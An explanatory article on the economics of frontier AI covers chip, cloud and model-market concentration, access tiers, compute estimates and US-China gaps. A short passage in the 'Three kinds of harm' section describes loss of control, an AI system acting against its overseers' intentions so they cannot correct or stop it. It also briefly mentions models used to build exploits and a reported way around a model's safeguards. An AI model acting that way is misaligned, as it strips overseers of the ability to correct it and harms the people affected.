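# Is frontier AI becoming more concentrated or more widely accessible, and does it matter for safety?

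## What would it mean for frontier AI to be concentrated or widely accessible?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and software agents that write code or do research with little supervision. Few companies can afford the enormous compute (the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models) needed to build one, but using one may take no more than a phone. The industry can therefore look as if a few large companies are pulling away from everyone else, and also as if a powerful technology is reaching more people at lower prices.

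Concentration is the degree to which a few firms or countries hold an input, a market or a capability. Access is about who can use a model, on what terms, and who can take that access away. Both matter for safety because they affect how many people could do harm with a model, how many developers a government would have to watch, and how much power the leading companies gain.

### The layers of the industry

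*Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Both are economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

The hardware layer consists mainly of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs GPUs and pays manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them. A 2026 policy brief by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90% in 2023. Gambacorta and Shreeti attribute that lead to an early start and to CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia bundles with its chips. Developers have built their software around CUDA, so moving to a rival such as AMD takes time and money even when the rival's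 chips are good.

Data center operators assemble the chips into servers, then connect and power them, and cloud providers sell access to the computing power, according to the OECD's work on AI infrastructure. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together held 74% of the global cloud market in 2023. That figure covers all cloud computing, so it is only a rough guide to AI. Training data, the third layer, is less concentrated, though Gambacorta and Shreeti expect companies with large stores of private user data to hold more of it as new public text runs short. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and frontier models are the strongest of them. Applications are the products people use.

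Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to appeal a parking fine. ChatGPT, an application owned by OpenAI, adds the earlier conversation and some standing instructions to the question and sends it all to a data center. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to an OpenAI foundation model. The model's parameters, which are numbers that OpenAI set months earlier using training data, are stored in the memory of a group of chips. The chips compute a reply one token at a time, and the application displays it.

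OpenAI supplies the top two layers of that query and relies on other companies for the bottom two. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) described an agreement that tied OpenAI exclusively to Microsoft's Azure, but OpenAI has since found other suppliers. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a data center under construction where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, all on AMD chips. In a few years the parking question might run on Oracle's machines or on TensorWave's, and the person asking would not notice.

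Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, holds user data, trains the Gemini model and owns the Gemini application. Economists call this vertical integration. They worry mainly about foreclosure, in which a firm that controls one layer can shut out rivals at another by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers. For instance, a cloud provider that also sells its own model could charge a competing developer more for chips.

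### Measuring concentration

A firm's market share is its percentage of the total, whether the total is sales, users or installed chips. The five-firm share adds up the percentages of the five largest firms. It is easy to read, but it gives no information about how those five compare with one another. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) does better on this point. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, defines it as the sum of every firm's squared percentage share:

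HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has 100% of the market and scores 100², or 10,000, while a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Two invented markets with fifteen firms each show why squaring the market shares matters.

| | Market A | Market B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest firm | 18% | 70% |
| Next four firms | 18% each | 5% each |
| Ten small firms | 1% each | 1% each |
| Five-firm share | 90% | 90% |
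| HHI | 1,630 | 5,010 |
| Equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI | 6.1 | 2.0 |

The leader of Market B contributes 4,900 points. The last row is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which is often the easiest way to picture a score. Market B has fifteen firms but is about as concentrated as a market split evenly between two. US agencies treat scores from 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything higher as highly concentrated, so the two markets fall into different categories despite their identical five-firm shares. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If the leader of Market B bought one of the 5% firms, the HHI would rise by 2 × 70 × 5 = 700 points. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power.

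These calculations require a definition of the market. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, officials calculate shares within a "relevant market", but the boundaries of an AI market are debatable. The New Mexico data center counts toward Oracle's share if the measure is who owns the chips, and toward OpenAI's if it is who uses them. Chips that Google designs and keeps for itself are never sold, but they still add to what Google can do. The agencies also chose their thresholds to judge mergers, so a score of 1,800 has no special meaning for safety.

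A market with few firms can still be contestable, meaning that new firms can easily enter and take customers from the leaders. A company with 70% of sales has little room to raise prices if its customers can leave in an afternoon and a newcomer can match its product within a year. OECD economists consider whether AI markets are contestable more important than how concentrated they are, and say contestability requires limited gatekeeping, low switching costs and no exclusionary behavior.

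Foundation models meet those conditions better than chips do. The OECD calls the model market "highly oligopolistic", but it also found that the number of developers offering the best performance at a given price grew from two to eight in three years. A model typically holds that position for only a few months. This is partly because a programmer who rents a model over the internet can often switch to a rival's by changing a little code. Replacing Nvidia means rewriting software and waiting years for someone to design and manufacture an alternative. A high HHI for chips is therefore more worrying than the same score for models, at least while model developers can still get chips on fair terms.

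### The ladder of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the common division between "open" and "closed" AI with a gradient, which runs from systems whose existence is secret to systems whose components are all public. Adapted to how companies now sell AI, the gradient has six steps.

| Step | What a user can do | What the developer can still withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- |
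| Internal use only | Nothing, unless the user works for the developer | Everything |
| Gated access | Send queries after winning approval, sometimes with fewer safety restrictions | Any user's approval, or the whole service |
| Paid access | Send queries through an application or from other software, and sometimes customize the model | Accounts, features and the model itself |
| Free access | Send queries, usually up to a limit | The same, and the free offer too |
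| Open weights | Download the parameters, run them privately, modify them and remove safeguards | Future versions and license rights, but not existing copies |
| Full release with data and code | All of that, plus inspect the training data and repeat the training | Future versions |

A developer can offer the same model at two levels of access. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its two top products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Mythos is for organizations that apply and are approved for security or biomedical work. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Anthropic's approval, rather than price, determines who can use Mythos.

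People with access to a restricted model can do a great deal with it. *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how Anthropic opened Mythos to approved government security teams through Amazon's cloud. It cites an analyst at the contractor Booz Allen who used an earlier version to review eight production systems in twelve days. Booz Allen says this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Because access gives such an advantage, the OECD counts selective access as a possible form of foreclosure. Its economists cite the restricted release of Mythos as a case where a decision made for security reasons could give the chosen companies an undue competitive edge.

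Access to a model can widen quickly and be withdrawn even faster. On June 9, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic had gone from limiting Mythos-level models to a handful of organizations to releasing a public version, Fable 5, in less than three months. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and a second model for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access would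 start to return on July 1.

Paying customers lost access to a product for almost three weeks because of a decision that neither they nor its developer had made. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that earlier writing on release treats access as a developer's decision about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead. The June order was a crude version of this kind of government control.

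No such order could have worked on an open-weight model. Officials might stop new downloads from the developer's site, but copies already on other people's machines would keep running. Solaiman notes that downloadable models are hard to track and that users can more easily weaken or disable their safety controls. Limiting downloads to approved users helps only a little, because those users can pass the files on. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

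People often call any downloadable model "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes models whose developers publish the weights but withhold other components from fully open models, whose source code and training data are also public. The difference matters most to researchers, who need the training data to find out why a model behaves as it does. Solaiman's examples of full release are GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built together. Both are years old and far behind today's frontier models.

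A higher step on the ladder gives users more control but doesn't always bring more users. Solaiman points out that personal computers are unlikely to be able to run large models, so a person who downloads one may still have to rent chips to run it. A free chatbot with usage limits can therefore reach far more people than a downloadable model that few have the hardware to run.

### When access widens and concentration rises

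Because of that need for rented chips, a single model release can widen access to AI while making the cloud market more concentrated. Imagine that companies rent 100 units of compute for AI, 60 of them from the three largest cloud providers. A developer then releases a strong open-weight model. Thousands of businesses that could not afford a closed model (one that outsiders can use only through its developer or an approved host) start running the free one, and together they need 50 more units. The three largest providers have the most spare chips, so they supply 45 of those units. Their market share rises from 60% to 70% (105 of 150 units).

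Recent figures are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. According to the OECD, the number of language models on offer grew from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Capital spending by the five largest US technology companies was forecast to rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $660 billion in 2026. But these figures don't show the companies' share of total spending, which would stay the same if everyone else's spending grew at the same rate. The price figure measures the cost per token, and AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the cost of a task can rise even as the price per token falls.

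### Three kinds of harm

"Safety" covers three different dangers here, and a change in concentration or access can reduce one while adding to another.

Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI model to do harm, for example to commit fraud, carry out a cyberattack or get help making a weapon. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders gain from strong models too. Some of the organizations in Anthropic's early gated program reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. The risk of misuse depends on who gets a capability first and how long the others have to prepare.

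Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. It can happen without anyone intending harm. It could begin inside the developer's own data center, so keeping a model from the public does not remove the danger.

The third danger is abuse of power by those who control AI. A company could use its lead to dominate markets or shape what billions of people read, and a government or a small group within one could use AI to escape the checks that normally restrain it. Solaiman counts concentrated power among the harms that a release decision should weigh, and describes the central tension as one between openness, which shares power, and closedness, which limits harm. That tension applies well to misuse and abuse of power, but less well to loss of control. Having fewer developers means fewer places where loss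 of control could start, but it may also mean fewer outsiders with enough access to notice.

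## Who owns and who uses the computing power?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI classes these five as hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centers. Google owns the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates its share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

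One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing the peak number of 8-bit calculations they can do per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training models, where raw calculating speed is usually the limit.

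Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "ownership" to mean control, loosely defined. It assigns some data centers to a single technology company even though outside investors own part of them. When a lab rents chips from a cloud provider, it counts those chips as the provider's.

### From chip sales to owners

No public register shows who has which chips, so Epoch uses chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides those chips among buyers. Google kept its TPUs for itself through 2025 and Amazon kept its Trainium chips, so those are easy to assign. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it sells to many companies and rarely names them.

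Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Using analysts' estimates, Epoch AI attributes about 21% of 2024 data center revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google. Epoch then compares these shares with what the companies spent on buildings and equipment. It raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, Nvidia's portion of Meta's spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch also allows for the 5% to 10% discount that hyperscalers get on servers, which lets them buy 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

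The five-company total is more reliable than the split between the companies, because Nvidia's statements constrain the total. Oracle's 2024 share depends on one research firm's estimate. For 2025, Epoch had no new analyst figures that separated Amazon from Google, so it gave them equal shares of Nvidia's sales. About a quarter of the computing power from Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch cannot list in full, most of them probably smaller cloud companies. Nvidia also records a sale when it delivers chips, often to a company that assembles servers, and the final owner may not switch them on for months.

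The latest figure is for the end of 2025, because Epoch's data for the first quarter of 2026 were not final. The hyperscalers' share could have moved either way since then. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of Google-designed TPUs to own itself, which could be 10% to 20% of all TPUs made in 2026. But the hyperscalers are spending enormous amounts too. In June, their spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and they can sustain that only by borrowing or drawing on savings.

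### The chip makers

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold chips equivalent to more than 13 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about 65% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that all makers had delivered. Google's TPUs made up 3.7 million, or nearly a fifth. Nvidia's share is lower than the OECD's figure of 90% mainly because the OECD counted only GPUs, which excludes TPUs. Without Google's chips, which Google didn't sell, Nvidia's share rises to about 80%.

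Nvidia's customers can't easily get more chips from other suppliers. Chip production began to limit the AI build-out in 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, and new factories take years to build. Nvidia therefore has some influence over which companies grow. It has used this influence partly to support smaller cloud companies, including by investing in them, because it doesn't want a few hyperscalers to dominate its customer base. The largest of these smaller companies, CoreWeave, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia's dominance in chips may therefore make the cloud market a little less concentrated.

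### The labs that use the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but they also need them for work outside their AI labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the SpaceX lab that makes the Grok models.

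| Lab | Median estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range (millions) | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% |

OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence. The evidence for OpenAI's figure is better because OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates the number of chips from that capacity, the power each Nvidia model draws, and the mix of models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives nearly the same number, 1.64 million chips.

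The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reasons to skew that number, so Epoch AI gives it a wide margin of error. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's, which seems low for a company with three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have been added late in the year, and its Amazon and Google chips are probably cheaper to rent, which could explain the low bill.

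Epoch estimates that DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s. Google owned 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch estimates that 69% of them were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those. The 46% is partly guesswork. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business, but that half includes both outside customers and businesses using Google's Gemini models. DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The estimate for Meta is uncertain for a similar reason, because Meta also needs chips for the systems that choose which posts and ads people see.

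Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had delivered about 20 million. If installation took three months, perhaps 16 million of those were running, and the five labs used 38% of working AI compute. If installation took six months, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share was close to half. The 38% estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which had concluded in May that the five probably used less than half.

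Epoch has no full breakdown of the rest of the computing power. Some of it runs systems that recommend videos and ads, and some belongs to smaller developers or to companies running open-weight models. Models for images, biology and robotics also use some. These uses get less attention than chatbots, but Meta's and Google's recommendation systems earn a lot of money, and neither company would readily give up the chips that run them.

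### One index, several markets

With the shares in the table, the HHI for the five labs is:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

That score is highly concentrated by the US agencies' standard, but nearly all of it comes from Epoch's decision to cover five developers, since five labs of equal size would score 2,000. Defining the market differently gives a very different result.

| Market | What the shares measure | HHI |
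| --- | --- | --- |
| The five labs only | Compute used, December 2025 | About 2,200 |
| All running AI compute | Compute used, December 2025 | About 330 to 560 |
| All AI compute delivered | Compute owned, end of 2025 | At least 1,150 |
| All AI compute delivered | Capacity by chip maker, end of 2025 | About 4,600 |
| All cloud infrastructure | Customer spending, second quarter of 2026 | At least 1,500 |

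The second row divides each lab's compute by 16 million instead of 6.1 million. OpenAI's share falls to 11% and SpaceXAI's to 4%. The low end of the range assumes every other user is tiny, while the high end assumes they are all as large as SpaceXAI. For ownership, the calculation uses 25% for Google and splits the remaining 46 points evenly among the other four hyperscalers. Any uneven split would raise the score.

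The five-lab market is more useful for judging who can train the next frontier model, since a small company running recommendation software doesn't compete with OpenAI. But the wider market also matters, because owners can reassign their chips. Google could move a million H100-equivalents from advertising or cloud customers to DeepMind, which would then have far more than OpenAI had in December.

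The cloud row is the easiest to misread because it covers much more than AI and leaves out chips that companies use for themselves. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter, based on data from Synergy Research Group. Amazon has the most cloud revenue, although Google has the most AI compute. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute but has no share of the cloud market because it has no cloud division.

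AI is changing the cloud market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter, with Google's share up three points from a year earlier and Amazon's down three. It also reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips, so it presumably got there by selling access to its models.

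### Renting from a rival

SpaceX built its data centers in Memphis for its own lab and now rents part of them to competitors. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX.

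Colossus 1 held about half of the compute that SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. Reassigning those chips to Anthropic in the table, with nothing else changed, raises Anthropic's share from 19% to 24%, lowers SpaceXAI's from 10% to 5%, and raises the five-lab HHI from about 2,200 to 2,360. The HHI for ownership stays the same because SpaceX still owns the building and the chips. Anyone hoping to control AI through compute would therefore need to know who is using the chips as well as who owns them.

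Arrangements like this are common. Anthropic rents from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Google and Amazon. Even Meta has signed a large deal with Google. Suppliers could use these deals to restrict their rivals' access to computing power (foreclosure), but so far they seem to prefer the revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reduced this risk by using several suppliers, and Anthropic has ordered its own TPUs, which would make it less dependent on renting.

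SpaceX is still competing in frontier AI, though it is renting out Colossus 1. In May it was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the computing power its lab had been using in total.

### What happens if the leading labs keep outgrowing the rest

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Anthropic was probably growing even faster than OpenAI. In May, Epoch worked out what would happen if this continued, starting from a combined share of 20% for the two companies. After *t* years their share would be:

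20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The labs' share of the world's computing power would reach about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It would pass 100% before the end of the sixth year, which is impossible, so either the labs' computing power must grow more slowly or world chip production must speed up.

More recent sales data give an earlier date. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data run to Nvidia's quarter ending in July 2026. If growth in the world total slows to that rate while the two labs keep quadrupling theirs each year, their share would double in about eighteen months and reach 80% in about three years. Both calculations project years ahead from a short record, and the labs' growth may well slow before then.

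OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, which gave it the money to compete for chips. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers these two labs the most likely cause. CNAS warned that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists.

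Once the labs have absorbed most of the spare compute, their growth depends on how many chips the world can make. For their compute to keep quadrupling, investment in chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. That investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically. If it doesn't, the labs could still improve their models with the compute they have, and chips would keep improving. The two companies might by then hold most of the world's AI compute without growing especially fast.

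### The gap between the United States and China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each owned more. China's share has been falling, according to Epoch AI. The United States restricts exports of the best chips to China, where Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute during 2025.

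China's 5% share doesn't include smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Even the highest figure would raise China's share to only about 13%, half of Google's.

The ownership figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. This was legal under US law as of May 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes several cases. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign cloud compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that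 is right, Chinese companies rent about as much compute abroad as they owned at the end of 2025, and the ownership figure greatly understates what they can use. However, a government could cut off access to rented chips far more easily than access to chips already in China.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how far behind Chinese hardware is. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that inferred how much power the computers could draw. Moving fans and a plume of water vapor suggested which buildings were running. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier.

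Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. Their 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger is one of China's largest sites, and they thought only two of the other Chinese data centers they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

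The main obstacle is chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers about 0.76 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each deliver about 2.5. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, based on the 170 megawatts listed in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia chips, gets about 860. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that, counting both the number of chips and their performance, Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

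China's large projects will add capacity but won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but it also reports that the record for the largest single data center has been doubling every seven months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at another Inner Mongolian site (TechNode, 2026), but it intends to use them to run models rather than train them, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

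A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, currently limits Huawei's output. Chinese production of this memory is growing, but Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will still have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

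## Is competition between model developers growing or shrinking?

Many more companies sell language models than two years ago. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The leading developers now take market share from each other, but few newcomers have joined them. In October 2026, three companies received 93% of the visits to seven large chatbot websites.

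### What the OECD counted

OECD economists use prices and benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They combine each model's scores into one measure of quality. Each month they find the cheapest model at every level of quality, and they call these models the AI Economic Frontier.

Suppose Model A scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, Model B also scores 60 but costs $4, and Model C scores 40 and costs 50 cents. B and C are on the frontier, but A isn't because B matches its score at a lower price. A developer can therefore reach this frontier with a cheap, mediocre model. The rise from two frontier developers to eight in three years means that more companies offer the best deal at some level of quality, but not that all eight can match the strongest model. The OECD also found that the United States and China produce the overwhelming majority of leading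 models, so buyers elsewhere can choose from many suppliers, but in few countries.

### How long leaders stay ahead

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines which models customers use. Most of its data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them existed in February.

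The ranking of developers by share also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% around the middle of the year, and xAI moved ahead after releasing a coding model in late August. The lead on benchmarks also began to change more often. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each the strongest available model for about a year, but from April 2024 a model rarely led for that long.

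OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers switch, because the service exists to make switching easy. It also has just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Many of its customers are start-ups, and nearly half of its recent traffic was for programming.

Demirer and colleagues also studied customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, who are likely to be larger and more established. In mid-2025, just over half of these firms used only one model in a given month, down from over 75% two years earlier. Most of the firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their tokens to one. Azure offered few popular models besides OpenAI's at the time, so its customers also had less reason to look for alternatives.

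New releases took few customers from rivals. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new use instead of replacing old use. Researchers at the University of Maryland (2026) found much the same in mobile apps through December 2025, with each major release enlarging the whole market. Developers have been able to grow without winning over each other's customers, but that will get harder when there are fewer new customers.

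Customers also have less choice for any particular job than the overall figures suggest. On OpenRouter, translation had an HHI close to 8,000. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, which is what two or three equal-sized developers would produce.

### Are three chatbots taking over?

Fideres, an economic consultancy, sees signs of consolidation in the chatbot market. It puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at around 85% in 2025 and roughly 91% in 2026, citing usage statistics from the website Command Linux. Estimates of website visits from the analytics company Similarweb show a smaller increase, with the three chatbots' shares adding up to 86.9% in mid-2025 and 88.9% in May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026).

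Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) has more recent Similarweb data. Momentic, a marketing agency, includes only seven chatbots, which makes each share a little higher. It leaves out Meta AI inside Meta's apps and large Chinese assistants such as Doubao. The last three rows below come from adding or squaring Momentic's shares.

| Share of web visits | May 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
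| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 7.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together | 88.0% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Three largest chatbots at the time | 92.9% | 91.3% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| HHI | 6,350 | 5,580 | 3,840 | 3,970 |

The apparent consolidation is mostly Claude overtaking DeepSeek. The combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rose five points, so Fideres is right about the direction. But Claude's share was tiny in May 2025, when DeepSeek was the third-largest chatbot. The combined share of the three largest chatbots at the time was almost identical in May 2025 and October 2026. In the PPC Land figures, counting DeepSeek instead of Claude in the first year turns a two-point rise into a two-point fall.

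The HHI fell by more than a third because ChatGPT lost so much of its share. In October 2026 the market was about as concentrated as one with 2.5 equal-sized firms, compared with 1.6 in May 2025. US agencies would still call that highly concentrated. The HHI also stopped falling in the spring, and the four smallest chatbots' combined share of visits has dropped from 12% to 7% since May 2025.

ChatGPT's visits in October 2026 were 2% lower than a year earlier, while total visits to the seven sites rose 27%. Gemini and Claude accounted for all of the increase. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes Gemini's growth to Google's existing products, including its search engine and Android, and Claude's to developers and heavy users who chose it deliberately. A start-up could hope to grow as Claude did, but not as Gemini did, because it has no widely used products to add a chatbot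 to.

Counting app use makes ChatGPT look far more dominant. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers web and app sessions for six chatbots in September. No rival reached 10% of sessions. ChatGPT had about 61 billion sessions that month but only about 6 billion web visits, which implies roughly nine-tenths of its use happens in apps.

Counting people has the opposite effect, because someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day adds ten sessions but only one user. By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of users worldwide, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower data in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026). Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's finding that the three chatbots together accounted for 89% of the time people spent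 in AI assistant apps.

Business customers are spread more evenly. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a Menlo Ventures survey put Anthropic's share of the enterprise market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%. These three shares contribute about 2,100 points to the HHI, roughly half the score for chatbot visits. However, Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its ranking warrants some caution.

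Revenue would be the best guide to which developers can pay for their next model, but the OECD says data on market shares are hard to obtain. Chatbot visits are a poor substitute because they leave out use through an API, the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 45% of Anthropic's revenue comes from its API. The Maryland researchers found that Claude had under 1% of the mobile app market but earned more than 40 times as much per user as Gemini. At that rate, an app with one-thirtieth of Gemini's users would earn more than Gemini.

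### Why the counts and the shares disagree

By December 2025, models from 85 developers had appeared on OpenRouter. Of those developers, 75 made open-weight models and only 10 made closed ones, a number that hadn't changed since April. But this count gives a company with ten customers the same weight as OpenAI. Dozens of companies can enter the market with open-weight models and barely affect the leaders' market shares.

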